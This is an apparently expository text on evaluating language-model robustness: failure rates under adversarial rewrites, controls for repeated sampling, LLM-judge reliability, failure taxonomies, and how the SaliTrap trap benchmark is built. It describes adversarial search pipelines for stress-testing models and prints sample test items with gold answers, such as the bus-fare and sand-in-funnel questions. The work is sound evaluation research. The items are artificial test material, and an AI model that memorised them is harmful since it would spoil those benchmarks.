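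A model's average score can stay stable while its results on individual questions change. Human annotators checked GPT-4.1-mini's answers to 50 maths problems under all 12 versions. For 32% of the problems, the model was right under some versions and wrong under others. A test failure rate counts these changes, so better scoring doesn't eliminate them.

For questions that have no answer, Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, uses a four-point scale. It also suits the passenger who can pay only with a photograph of a £20 note:

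| Score | What the reply does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rejects the premise or asks for what is missing | "The driver won't accept a photograph, so you won't get any change." |
| 0.75 | Expresses doubt but doesn't reject the premise | "I'm not sure the driver will take that." |
| 0.25 | Stays on topic without addressing the problem or giving an answer | "Change is the amount you pay minus the fare." |
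| 0 | Answers as if the premise were sound | "£17." |

Golsefid's judge never used one of its four scores, so three labels, as in BullshitBench, may be enough. The tester should decide before the test which scores count as failures.

People should review every answer that two judges disagree on, plus a random sample of those they agree on, since both judges can make the same mistake. The reviewers shouldn't see the judges' verdicts.

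### Five causes of false failures

| Cause | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong gold answer | The tester subtracts £3 from £20 and writes down £16. | Two people work out the answer separately. |
| Changed task | The rewrite asks how much money is left after travelling there and back. | Someone answers the rewrite without seeing the seed question. |
| Judge's error | The judge marks "seventeen pounds" wrong. | People review the recorded failures. |
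| Random error | The model answers £17 in 19 runs and £18 in one. | The tester asks the same question many times. |
| Defensible reading | "It's £3 each way and I'm going into town with a £20 note. How much change?" could mean a single (£17) or a return (£14). | The tester accepts both answers or drops the rewrite. |

Wrong gold answers are less of a problem for meaning-preserving rewrites, because the tester uses only seeds where the model's answer matched the gold answer. A seed with a wrong gold answer is used only if the model gave the same wrong answer. Trap questions lack this protection because their gold answers are new.

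A changed task and random error can both affect the same result. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) compared models' scores on 100 school maths problems with their scores on 50 sets of new versions made from templates. If the new versions contain larger numbers, the arithmetic is harder, so a lower score doesn't show that a model had memorised the originals. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) repeats the experiment with a statistical model that separates the effect of larger numbers from the effect of using new versions.

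The significance test in *GSM-Symbolic* also treated the score on the original 100 problems as exact. Ivanova and colleagues objected that this score is also an estimate from a sample. A model that solves 90 of 100 problems has a standard error of 3 points, so a drop of 2 or 3 points could easily be chance.

### How repeated attempts inflate the failure rate

If a model errs independently on a share p of tries, the chance of at least one error in n tries is

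chance of at least one error = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With an error rate of 5%, the chance of at least one error in 15 tries is 1 − 0.95^15, or about 54%. A tester who asked 100 questions 15 times each, without rewording them, would therefore record at least one failure on about 54 of them.

| Error rate per try | 1 try | 5 tries | 15 tries | 50 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 5% | 14% | 39% |
| 5% | 5% | 23% | 54% | 92% |
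| 10% | 10% | 41% | 79% | 99% |

Real questions differ in difficulty, which lowers these figures. If a model never errs on half the questions and errs 10% of the time on the rest, its average error rate is still 5%, but it fails only about 40% of the questions at least once in 15 tries.

The tester therefore needs a control that uses the same seeds, judge and number of attempts, but no adversarial rewriting. Repeating the original question measures the model's ordinary randomness. Plain paraphrases measure that randomness plus the effect of any change in wording. Suppose a model fails 30% of seeds with repeats, 45% with plain paraphrases and 60% with adversarial rewrites. Only the 15-point difference between plain paraphrases and adversarial rewrites is evidence that the adversarial techniques had an effect of their own.

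Paraphrases matter most at temperature 0, where a model gives nearly the same reply to the same prompt each time. A tester who only repeated the prompt would see almost no random error, even though any small change in wording might flip a borderline answer.

Each seed in the control should get the full number of attempts, rather than the number the search used. A search stops when it finds a failure, so matching its count would give the most fragile questions the fewest attempts.

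Plain paraphrases are easy to produce. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) used a model to paraphrase 53,966 benchmark questions, then checked that the new versions kept the original meaning. The model refused only 31 of the questions. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) avoids the problem of repeated attempts by asking each question once in its original form and once as a paraphrase, and comparing the scores.

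### MASTER's control

People confirmed 117 of 120 failures that MASTER had recorded, so altered problems and judging errors explain few of them. But a model can also give a wrong answer by chance. To test for this, Hou and colleagues asked two target models the original questions "the same number of times as MASTER performs". The table shows test failure rates in per cent.

| Target model | Problem set | Repeats | MASTER |
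|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | GSM8K | 68.00 | 94.00 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | MATH-500 | 78.05 | 88.59 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-LLaMA-8B | GSM8K | 39.33 | 61.67 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-LLaMA-8B | MATH-500 | 42.02 | 62.74 |

Hou and colleagues conclude that the failures come mainly from the rewriting. The table doesn't support that, because repeats alone produced failure rates 64% to 88% as high as MASTER's. Even a fairly reliable model can produce such rates. If all questions were equally difficult, an error rate of 3.3% per try over 15 repeats would be enough to produce the DeepSeek model's 39.33% failure rate.

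However, like the comparison with GSM-Plus, this one used different temperatures, 0.6 for the repeats and 0 for MASTER. Repeats at 0 would have caused far fewer failures. A fair comparison would use the same temperature for both and add plain paraphrases.

A second experiment is better evidence for MASTER. Hou and colleagues retested each model five more times on the rewrites it had failed, again at 0.6. The models answered correctly 41% to 54% of the time. If the original failures had been rare accidents, the models should have got nearly all of these right. But the original questions were probably harder than average, and a model may have solved them only by luck. Asking each original question five times would show how much of the difficulty came from the rewriting.

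### Hardening problems on one group of models and testing others

Sayeedi, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?*, searched for difficult rewrites with one group of models and then tested 12 others, so the extra attempts didn't directly inflate the final scores. Their benchmark has 12 pairs of programming problems. Each pair matches a problem that has a fast algorithm with one that is NP-complete, meaning nobody knows an algorithm that solves every large case quickly. For example, a program can quickly decide whether two colours are enough to colour the points of a network so that no connected points match, but the same problem with three colours is NP-complete.

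Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrote each problem and four coding models tried to solve it. If any succeeded, another model identified the shortcut they had used, and Gemini rewrote the problem to remove it. This continued until all four had failed, or for up to ten rounds. Several checks kept the rewrites valid:

- A program ran the reference solution on the examples in each rewrite and confirmed the stated output.
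- A model outside the group of four had to solve the rewrite.
- GPT-5.6 Luna graded clarity, completeness, faithfulness and naturalness, and accepted only rewrites with full marks for faithfulness.
- Three students compared 480 rewrites with their originals and found 20 (4.2%) that changed the task or introduced an error.

Sayeedi and colleagues removed those 20. If the unchecked statements are faulty at the same rate, about 70 of the benchmark's 2,114 statements are still faulty.

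Each of the 12 models wrote one program per statement, and the program had to pass every test. On average, the models solved 63.8% of the statements that had a fast algorithm and 35.4% of the NP-complete ones. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 94.4% and 68.4%, respectively. Hardening reduced average accuracy from 86.0% to 56.4% on problems that had a fast algorithm and from 61.4% to 41.9% on NP-complete ones.

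Sayeedi and colleagues suggest that the models had partly relied on familiar textbook wording. That is plausible, but the problems with fast algorithms also went through more rounds of rewriting (6.62 on average, against 4.96), which may partly explain their larger drop.

The paper did not use plain paraphrases as a control. The rewritten statements average 378 words, so length alone may have caused some of the errors. Testing plain versions of the same length would help separate the effect of length from that of the rewording. The baseline accuracy is also unclear. The paper reports 86.0% and 61.4% as accuracy on the original problems, but an appendix gives the same figures for "depth" zero, when Gemini had already rewritten the problems once.

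Sayeedi and colleagues tested whether the results carried over to Kimi K3, a model that wasn't used in the rewriting. It solved 87% of the hardened problems that have a fast algorithm and 37% of the NP-complete ones. Kimi K3 therefore also has a gap between the two classes, but without its scores before hardening, these results don't show that the rewriting made the problems harder for it.

Some failures had little to do with understanding the problem. For the NP-complete problems, the scoring program had counted crashes as wrong answers. When Sayeedi and colleagues reran 300 of the programs marked wrong, 170 crashed. Nearly half the crashes came from code that Python couldn't parse, often because the reply had reached its length limit or had prose mixed into the code. One program failed because it needed a package that the test computer didn't have. A tester should count such cases separately,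 because a longer output limit or another package might remove them.

### Measuring how much a rewrite changes

A rewriter told to change a question drastically may alter only a few words. If the tester still records the change as severe, the model will look more robust than it is. Golsefid therefore labels each rewrite by its measured severity. A rewrite intended to be level 3 that measures as level 2 counts as level 2.

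For five of the seven types of change, the level depends on

magnitude = 1 − 2M ÷ T

where M is the number of matching characters and T is the combined length of the two texts. Like edit distance, this ignores whether a change matters. Irrelevant sentences that double a question's length give a magnitude of 0.33 whether they are distracting or dull. For conflicting instructions, the level depends on how forceful the added instruction is. For unanswerable questions, the levels are five separate categories.

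Golsefid started with 100 school maths problems and generated 5,673 candidates, of which 4,473 (78.9%) passed automatic checks. Besides accuracy, there are two main measures:

stability = sum of (score × magnitude) ÷ sum of magnitudes

collapse point = lowest level where accuracy is below 80% of the model's original accuracy

Suppose a model is right on a rewrite with a magnitude of 0.1 and wrong on one with a magnitude of 0.4. Its accuracy is 50%, but its stability is 0.1 ÷ 0.5, or 20%. The original accuracy is an average over three runs of each problem, so it depends less on luck.

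The table shows stability, with the collapse point in brackets if there was one.

| Change | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o-mini | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| Paraphrase | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| Typos and other noise | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.47 (2) |
| Formatting | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Irrelevant sentences | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.68 (1) | 0.73 |
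| Extra background | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.65 (3) | 0.78 |
| Conflicting instructions | 0.87 (5) | 0.74 (5) | 0.69 (2) | 0.56 (4) |
| No possible answer | 0.70 (3) | 0.66 (3) | 0.71 (3) | 0.77 (5) |

Paraphrases had little effect when each model answered each one once and nobody had chosen the paraphrases for causing failures. MASTER lacks this kind of baseline, although the models here differ from those it tested.

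On unanswerable questions, the models scored 0.92 to 0.95 when essential information was missing, but the three larger ones scored only 0.07 to 0.08 when a premise was impossible. All the models had instructions to return a final number, which may have made them less likely to flag a problem with the question. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same models usually flagged missing information.

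Golsefid's overall accuracy curve falls sharply at level 5, partly because of how the levels are numbered. Level 5 includes the questions with impossible premises, which Golsefid placed there by category rather than by measured severity. GPT-4o-mini, one of the models under test, judged the answers to these questions, and Golsefid didn't check its scores against human ones.

### How often judges are wrong

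The best judges are accurate when they have the gold answer. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, tested 60 judges, combining ten models, three prompts and two levels of reasoning. Each judge marked 600 answers to difficult questions. Their average accuracy was 96.5%, and more reasoning made no real difference. The true figure may be lower, because a verdict counted as correct whenever at least 90% of the judges agreed on it, even if they were wrong.

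The researchers settled the remaining 47 answers by hand. On these, two judges that differed only in their model disagreed 36.5% of the time.

Judges with similar accuracy made different kinds of mistakes. Accepting wrong answers accounted for 81.3% of errors with a minimal prompt, but 52.4% with a long, detailed one. Since overall accuracy hardly changed, the detailed prompt must have led judges to reject more correct answers, the error that creates false failures.

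These errors also add up over repeated attempts. A judge that wrongly rejects 1% of correct answers has a 14% chance of doing so at least once in 15 tries, and MASTER stops at the first recorded failure.

Judges are less reliable when the question calls for more interpretation:

- In *SciIntBench* (2026), a test of whether models respect research integrity, GPT-5.5 agreed with the majority of three people on 90.8% of replies and Claude Opus 4.7 on 91.5%. Agreement was lowest when prompts hid their purpose. Claude also failed to return a usable verdict on 4.5% of all replies.
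- In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), a small study of a chatbot that explains university policy, GPT-5.4 gave answers an average of 1.44 out of 2 for correctness, while people gave 1.24. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.144.
- In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), rewording the judge's own instructions changed which of two replies GPT-4.1-mini preferred on three of ten questions. This is a tiny sample and an old model, but it shows that judges can be sensitive to wording too.

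Vaugrante and Hagendorff recommend combining two or three models to judge answers. This helps less if the models make the same mistakes, as *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found in a test on medical answers. On 92 items that a specialised judge had got wrong, three language models gave the same wrong verdict 55.8% of the time, compared with the 27.5% expected if their errors were independent.

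*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that human reviewers also make mistakes, so comparing a judge with them only measures agreement. This hardly matters for the bus question, but when a premise is disputed, the reviewers should look up the facts before they vote.

### What to report

A reader needs at least the following to interpret a test failure rate:

- **Attempts per seed.** Give the maximum and the average number used, along with the temperature.
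- **Acceptance rate.** Give the share of rewrites that passed the checks, and say who or what did the checking.
- **Control failure rate.** Use the same seeds and the same number of attempts, with plain paraphrases or repeats.
- **Judge agreement.** Compare the judge with people on recorded failures and on correct answers separately. Name the judge, publish its prompt and count the unusable verdicts.
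- **Model version and date.** Give these for the judge as well as the target model, because companies sometimes update models without changing their names.

For example, a tester might write: "On 3 December 2026, we tested the model at temperature 0 on 200 seeds, with up to 15 attempts each. We accepted 81% of the rewrites. The failure rate was 42% with adversarial rewrites and 29% with plain paraphrases. People confirmed 96 of 100 recorded failures and 99 of 100 correct answers."

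## Sorting failures into a taxonomy

A test failure rate measures how often a model fails but doesn't describe the failures. To describe them, researchers sort wrong answers into a failure taxonomy, a set of defined categories such as "used an irrelevant number". Many taxonomies mix up how the rewrite changed the question, what the answer got wrong and why the model made the mistake, so it helps to separate these before sorting.

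### The rewrite, the error and the cause

Take the rewrite "The bus fare is £3. Yesterday I paid £2. How much change should I get from a £20 note today?" The model answers £15 instead of £17.

- **The rewrite** added an irrelevant number. The tester can see this by comparing it with the seed question.
- **The error** was to subtract £2 as well as £3. The model's working will usually confirm this.
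- **The cause** is unknown. The model may tend to use every number in a sum, it may have misread "yesterday", or it may have slipped by chance.

Finding the cause takes an experiment. The tester can ask each version 20 times, and if £15 is about as rare as wrong answers to the seed, chance is a good explanation. Otherwise, the tester can change £2 to £5. If the answer drops to £12, the model is subtracting the extra number. The tester can then check for the misreading by replacing "Yesterday I paid £2" with "My sister paid £2 on her bus". If the model still subtracts the £2, the word "yesterday" isn't the cause. These tests show which parts of the question affect the answer, but not what happens inside the model.

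One rewrite can also lead to several errors. In the problem about 16 glasses and an irrelevant vase, where the right total is $64, Hou and colleagues recorded four different wrong answers. One model added the vase, another misread the discount, and Gemma-2-2B ignored the discount and answered $80. LLaMA-3.2-1B correctly calculated $24 for the eight discounted glasses, but then subtracted this from $80 and got $56. Sorting by rewrite would put all four answers under "irrelevant detail", although only one of them used the vase.

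### Types written by people and extended by a model

For MASTER's failures, Hou and colleagues wrote six weakness types by hand. Qwen2.5-32B then compared each failed rewrite with the original question and the model's two answers. It chose a type from the list or, if none fitted, proposed a new one and merged it with any similar type. Four types covered 80% of the failures:

| Weakness type (shortened) | Rewritten problem | What the model did |
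|---|---|---|
| Breakdown in sequential reasoning | Of 20 dance students, 20% take contemporary and 25% of the rest take jazz. | Took 25% of all 20 students instead of the remaining 16 |
| Reliance on irrelevant details | A 20 cm candle burns down 2 cm an hour for four hours. How much shorter is it? | Answered 12 cm, the height left, instead of 8 cm |
| Insufficient information extraction | What do Grace and Alex weigh together, ignoring their light training gear? | Answered 498.5 pounds instead of 623 |
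| Over-sensitivity to numerical variations | Joseph spent $500 in May and $60 less in June, partly through savings on fuel. What was the total? | Answered $560 instead of $940 |

These examples give little reason to trust the labels. The rewrite about Joseph changed no numbers, so it can't show sensitivity to numerical variations. In the weight problem, Qwen's explanation attributes the error to the training gear, which added only half a pound. The model's main mistake was to leave out Grace, who weighs 125 pounds. That failure would fit "reliance on irrelevant details" about as well as the label it got.

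The labelling prompt contributes to the problem because it presents the error as caused by the modifications and requires Qwen to name the weakness revealed, with no label for a chance mistake. Yet when Hou and colleagues repeatedly asked two of these models the original questions, both answered many of the questions wrong at least once.

Hou and colleagues found a similar mix of weaknesses in every model and suggest that the problems may be inherent in current models. Another explanation is that a single labeller using one list of broad types tends to produce a similar mix whatever it labels. Having people label a sample could help decide between these explanations.

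*CangjieBench* (2026), which tests coding in a little-used programming language, uses two models from different companies to label failures. Their agreement is stronger evidence than agreement between two runs of one model. The categories came from 788 failed attempts by GPT-5. Weaker models would have been a poor source because almost all their failures came from using another language's syntax, which hid any other weaknesses.

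### Clustering the failures

*ProbeLLM* doesn't start with a list of types. It collects failures, groups similar ones automatically and then has a model describe each group.

The search begins with benchmark questions and develops new ones from them. "Macro" steps move to a topic that the search has barely covered, while "micro" steps make small changes, such as replacing a name. Many of the results are therefore new questions, not meaning-preserving rewrites. The model that writes them can search the web and run Python code to check the gold answers. To decide which question to develop next, the search calculates

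score = f + β × √(ln N ÷ n)

where f is the share of the question's follow-ups that the target model failed, n is how often the search has developed the question, N is the same count for its parent, and β sets how strongly the search favours neglected questions. With β at 1 and N at 12, a question with 6 failures in 10 follow-ups scores 0.60 + 0.50 = 1.10. One with a single failure in 2 follow-ups scores 0.50 + 1.11 = 1.61, so the search tries that one next, even though its failure rate is lower.

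GPT-5.2 then describes how each wrong answer differs from the right one. The program combines this description with the question and converts the text into an embedding. A clustering method called HDBSCAN finds regions where many embeddings lie close together and treats each region as a cluster. It doesn't require the number of clusters in advance, and it leaves isolated failures out as "noise". Without the descriptions, the clusters would mostly reflect the questions' topics.

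Finally, a model writes a description of each cluster. Its prompt contains a few typical failures and some from the edge of the cluster, each paired with a similar question that the target model got right. These pairs help keep the description from being too broad. For example, if the target model wrongly subtracts yesterday's fare but ignores the bus's route number, "uses irrelevant prices" is a better description than "uses irrelevant numbers".

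The noise rate is the share of failures that belong to no cluster. It ranged from 31.7% for Grok 4.1 Fast to 50.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the taxonomy leaves about half of Claude's failures unclassified. On Llama 3.1 8B, the rate was 37.0%, compared with 60.9% and 77.2% for two earlier automatic methods, AutoDetect and PAIR. Some noise is desirable because one-off mistakes shouldn't be forced into a category. A low rate can also be misleading, since micro steps produce near-copies of a question, which cluster easily.

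The same problem affects the number of clusters. For Llama, *ProbeLLM* found 19 clusters with an average of 12.6 failures each, while existing benchmarks gave 4 clusters with an average of 60.3. Both sets contain about 240 clustered failures, so the larger number of clusters doesn't come from having more failures. The search may have found more kinds of weakness, or it may have produced more groups of closely similar questions.

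In a human check of the clusters, five annotators saw sets of five failures, four from one cluster and one from another, and picked out the odd one 93.3% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the embeddings include the question, so the annotators may sometimes have recognised the odd one by its topic. For example, one of GPT-5.2's clusters is called "Hyperfine Splitting in EPR Spectroscopy", which is a topic in physics and chemistry rather than a type of error.

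The clusters are only moderately stable. The researchers repeated the grouping with 25 combinations of HDBSCAN settings. Pairs of failures that shared a cluster at least once did so in 55% to 82% of the combinations on average, depending on the target model. The researchers call this consistently high, which overstates the lower figure. The number of clusters may also depend on which model writes the questions. GPT-5.2's failures formed 10 clusters when either Claude 4.5 Sonnet or Llama 3.3 wrote the questions, but only 5 in a separate comparison of GPT models. A drop in the number of clusters is therefore weak evidence that a newer model has fewer kinds of weakness.

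### Labelling in repeated rounds

Wang, Huang and colleagues classify what the rewrites did. Their system looks for rewriting mechanisms, the features thought to cause the errors, and revises its list over several rounds. Some of its labels are computable, meaning that a program can check them by counting something. Each round works like this:

1. A language model reads successful rewrites and marks each mechanism on the current list as present or absent.
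2. A program takes a measurement for each mechanism, such as the number of matches for a text pattern, the share of punctuation, the length or the depth of nested brackets.
3. The program sets a threshold for each measurement, choosing the one that best matches the model's marks.
4. It removes mechanisms that match the marks poorly or that the model rarely finds.
5. The model proposes new mechanisms, using rewrites in which it found none of the current ones.

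The measure of matching in step 3 is F1:

F1 = 2 × hits ÷ (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

Suppose the mechanism is "overlong question", and five rewrites have 60, 90, 140, 150 and 210 characters. The model marks only the 140- and 210-character ones as overlong. A threshold of 100 characters gives two hits, one false alarm and no misses, so F1 is 4 ÷ 5, or 0.80. A threshold of 200 gives one hit, no false alarms and one miss, so F1 is 2 ÷ 3, or 0.67. The program would choose 100 because its F1 is higher.

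According to the paper's appendix, the process stops after a maximum number of rounds or when two percentages have almost stopped changing: the share of rewrites in which the model finds at least one mechanism, and the share in which the program confirms at least one of the model's marks. The main text gives a different rule, which also requires enough agreement between annotators. That requirement matters because a list of mechanisms can stop changing and still be poor.

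Abstract labels cover features that are hard to count, such as ambiguity and framing. A model names and defines them after reading several successful rewrites, then groups the computable mechanisms under them. The labels covered more rewrites in later rounds, and the model reused them more often. Wang, Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't show the labels are correct.

They see stronger evidence in the computable labels, whose accuracy rose from round to round. But the thresholds are fitted to a model's marks, so a high F1 shows only that a program can reproduce those marks. If the model marks every long question as "overlong", a length rule will match its marks perfectly, whether or not length caused the target model to fail. Step 4 also removes the mechanisms with the lowest F1, which would tend to raise accuracy even if no mechanism had any effect.

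Another gap is that the system labels only successful rewrites. If 80% of them were overlong, length would look important even if 80% of the unsuccessful ones were overlong too. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), a study of models that debate with each other, includes this comparison. The researchers labelled failed debates and 500 that had reached the right answer, using a prompt that didn't reveal the outcome.

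Even a clear difference between successful and unsuccessful rewrites would only be a correlation. To test whether excessive length causes failures, the tester could shorten the overlong rewrites without changing anything else and see whether the failures disappear. Wang, Huang and colleagues come closest to an experiment when they use labels as hints for the rewriter, but a hint can change many features of a rewrite at once.

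### Turning failures into new questions

A taxonomy is more convincing if it can predict failures that nobody has seen yet. In *STRESSEVAL*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026) used failures to write new test questions. They started with 449 questions that GPT-5.2 had answered incorrectly, each with a source such as a text, a table or a knowledge graph (a network of linked facts).

GPT-5.2 analysed each failure and wrote a "difficulty card", which names the reasoning step that failed and the feature of the question that triggered the failure. In one example, the question is which of two plans is cheaper per month, but the table lists one price by the month and the other by the year. The failed step is converting the prices to the same period, and the trigger is the mix of monthly and yearly prices. GPT-5.2 also removed names and other specifics so that the pattern could be applied to another subject.

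The next step depends on the type of failure:

- If the source contained everything needed, GPT-5.2 invents a new source with fictional names. It plans the reasoning and a trap that fits the card, then writes the question.
- If the source lacked a necessary fact, GPT-5.2 keeps the source and writes a question that depends on the same missing fact plus another one.

Two reviewer models then check that each question is answerable and matches its card. This produced 1,929 questions covering 30 root causes. Human annotators judged 98.5% of a sample answerable and 93.8% faithful to the card. Of the ten models tested, Gemini 3 Pro scored highest at 46.4%, and GPT-5.2 scored 34.3%.

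The 900 questions built on missing facts say little about the taxonomy, because a model that doesn't know a fact will probably fail any question that depends on it. The questions with fictional sources are a better test. This table compares GPT-5.2's failure rates on them with those on the original questions, calculated from the paper's counts and scores:

| Source | Original questions failed (%) | New questions failed (%) |
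|---|---|---|
| Text | 29.2 | 73.2 |
| Knowledge graph | 5.3 | 50.4 |
| Table | 4.7 | 26.2 |

The patterns seem to carry over to new subjects, although GPT-5.2 solved about three-quarters of the new table questions. But these questions contain deliberate traps, which could make them harder whatever pattern they follow. A good control would use equally elaborate traps based on questions that GPT-5.2 had answered correctly.

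When Chen and colleagues left out the error analysis, DeepSeek V3.2's score rose from 14.8% to 68.9% on text questions, from 33.2% to 40.3% on knowledge graphs and from 50.3% to 61.7% on tables. The analysis therefore helped produce questions that were hard for a different model too.

Individual diagnoses can still be wrong. For text questions, GPT-5.2 has to reconstruct a "plausible" chain of reasoning that uses at least two passages and leads to the wrong answer. If the tested model had taken its answer from a single passage, the reconstruction would still include a second.

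### What makes a good taxonomy

Two people who read the definitions should usually choose the same category. To see how a tester can check this, suppose two annotators label five wrong answers, using these definitions:

- **Wrong reading:** the answer takes a word or phrase in the wrong sense.
- **Irrelevant number:** the answer uses a figure that doesn't belong in the calculation.
- **Missed condition:** the answer ignores a fact that rules out the usual answer.

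| Rewrite | Model's answer | Annotator A | Annotator B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The fare is £3. I gave the driver a £20 note and a note from my mother. How much change did I get?" | £37 | Wrong reading | Wrong reading |
| "The fare is £3. Yesterday I paid £2. How much change should I get from a £20 note today?" | £15 | Irrelevant number | Irrelevant number |
| "The fare is £3. All I have to pay with is a photograph of a £20 note. How much change should I get?" | £17 | Missed condition | Missed condition |
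| "I have a £20 note. The fare is normally £3 but buses are free today. How much change?" | £17 | Missed condition | Irrelevant number |
| "This bus costs a million pounds! The driver wants £3 and I have a £20 note. How much change should I get?" | "You can't afford it." | Wrong reading | Irrelevant number |

They agree on three of the five answers, or 60%, but some of that agreement could be luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

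kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Annotator A used the three labels 2, 1 and 2 times, in the order of the definitions, and B used them 1, 3 and 1 times. Chance agreement is therefore (2 × 1 + 1 × 3 + 2 × 1) ÷ 25, or 0.28. Kappa is (0.60 − 0.28) ÷ 0.72, or about 0.44, which is too low for comparing how often each error occurs. Five answers are also far too few for a real test. If B had chosen "missed condition" for the free bus, that one change would have raised kappa to 0.71.

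Both disagreements come from overlapping categories. The £3 figure no longer applies, and using it also means missing the free travel. The tester could tell annotators to choose "irrelevant number" only when nothing else fits, then measure agreement again on fresh answers. But that rule would reduce B's count of irrelevant numbers from three to one. The tester could avoid this by letting annotators choose several labels and reporting all of them.

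*Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026) found the same problem on a larger scale. Its categories overlapped on half of all failures, and swapping the order of two tests changed the most common category for 11 of 12 models. Other raters largely agreed with the study's automatic labeller on whether answers were correct (kappa 0.854 to 0.932). They agreed much less with it on whether a failure belonged to the category being studied (kappa 0.049 to 0.348).

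Low agreement between labellers can mean that the category is vague or that one labeller is unusual. The researchers added a second, independent round of human labelling to find out which. Without it, they would have wrongly blamed the category. Some of the disagreement came from faulty test items, where the question and its reference answer did not match. In these cases, the model had solved the question it was given, but the automatic labeller recorded a reasoning failure.

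A taxonomy should also cover most failures, though vague categories make this easy. "Reasoning error" would cover nearly everything in the table above without explaining any of it. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, three annotators described each of 200 failed debates in their own words before they saw the categories. The researchers then checked how many of these descriptions fit the taxonomy. This is a fairer test than asking people to choose from a finished list, which encourages them to make every failure fit.

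The categories should stay much the same when the labeller or the target model changes. *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark that checks individual steps of reasoning, derived eight error categories from critiques by Qwen3.5-27B, then repeated the process with Gemma-4-31B. It reports that the two models produced the same categories but attributed different shares of errors to them. The list of categories may therefore be more reliable than the percentages, so findings such as MASTER's 80% should be treated with caution. Changing the target model is a separate test. It matters because a taxonomy based only on the weaker models' failures in *CangjieBench* would have been mostly about syntax.

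The hardest requirement is to predict new failures. If "irrelevant number" is a real weakness of the target model, the model should fail more often on new questions about cinema tickets or train fares when they include an irrelevant price. The tester can write 50 such questions and 50 controls of the same length whose irrelevant detail contains no number. The tester should record the prediction before testing the model on any of them.

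## A complete run: building and scoring the SaliTrap benchmark

Someone wants to wash their car, and the car wash is 50 metres away. Should they walk or drive? They should drive, because the car has to be there. In February 2026 a Mastodon user asked Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral this question. All four recommended walking, according to Jo's *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026).

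Wu and colleagues built SaliTrap around this kind of mistake, which they call salience bias. In the car-wash question, the short distance is the most noticeable detail, so the model reasons about it and overlooks the car. One of that question's two options is right, whereas SaliTrap's 1,145 items ask for help with tasks that nobody could carry out. A model passes only if it explains the problem and declines the task.

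### The parts of an item

One item asks about moving 300 kg of sand with a funnel. Like the other published examples, it is a translation from Chinese. It has five parts:

- a prompt, in which a worker has to carry the sand 120 metres in an open funnel, with at most 8 kg per load and a charge of 8 yuan per trip, and the user asks how many trips this will take and what they will cost;
- a trap core, which states in one sentence why the task is impossible;
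- a gold answer, which explains that the sand would run straight out of the funnel;
- a list of the numerical distractors, here the distances, weights, times and prices;
- a label for the type of trap.

| Trap type | Items | Average distractors | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing prerequisite | 195 | 6.9 | Carrying sand in an open funnel |
| Environmental mismatch | 164 | 6.6 | Using a lighter 50 metres under water |
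| Temporal or physiological violation | 301 | 5.4 | Studying in two days' time to raise the mark of a past exam |
| Rule mismatch | 485 | 5.9 | Paying a supermarket with amusement-park tokens |

Rule mismatches are a form of category blurring. The pipeline was designed to produce equal numbers of each type, but rule mismatches make up 42% of the final set, so they affect the overall scores more than any other type.

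### From seeds to accepted items

Experts write the first seeds, and a model generates more in small batches. Its prompt defines the trap type, gives examples, suggests a neglected object or setting, and lists recent seeds to avoid. Filters then remove duplicates. One rejects a seed that repeats an earlier combination of tool, object and action. Others compare the characters in two texts:

similarity = characters that appear in both ÷ characters that appear in either

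The program replaces every number with a placeholder first, so changing 300 kg to 400 kg doesn't make a new seed.

Another model applies an "eraser test", which deletes the numbers, prices and routes. The rest must still contain a clear contradiction, as "carry sand in an open funnel" does. Each candidate then faces three checkers:

- The truth checker makes sure that the task is still impossible. A rewriter that plugged the funnel would have removed the trap.
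- The alignment checker repeats the eraser test and looks for a sub-task escape, such as a separate question about the price of 38 trips.
- The naturalness checker gives five scores from 1 to 5, for qualities such as brevity and whether the numbers serve a real decision. They must average at least 3.5.

A solver, which stands in for the target model, now tries the candidate. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro take turns in this role. Claude Opus 4.7 is also the judge and the rewriter. What happens next depends on the solver's reply and the naturalness score:

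| Solver's reply | Naturalness | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Falls for the trap | High | Accept the candidate |
| Falls for the trap | Low | Rewrite it to sound more natural |
| Spots the trap and declines | High | Rewrite it to hide the trap better |

A rewrite goes back through the same checks, and a branch ends after several rounds without improvement. The solver and judge are then rerun five times on each accepted candidate, which stays only if the majority label matches the first one. Up to five candidates per seed enter the benchmark, so the 1,145 items come from at least 229 seeds. Items from the same seed share a trap, which makes the set less varied than its size suggests.

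The average naturalness score was 4.0, but the published examples don't read much like real messages. The funnel prompt ends with "Ignore the weight of the funnel itself", which sounds like an instruction from a physics exam. Another item describes a magnetic field with a radius of two kilometres and a strength of 15,000 gauss, about that of a hospital MRI scanner.

### Five labels and four metrics

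The judge gives each reply one of five labels. The example replies here are invented.

| Label | What the model does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Strict pass | Spots the trap early and declines | "A funnel can't hold sand, so this won't work." |
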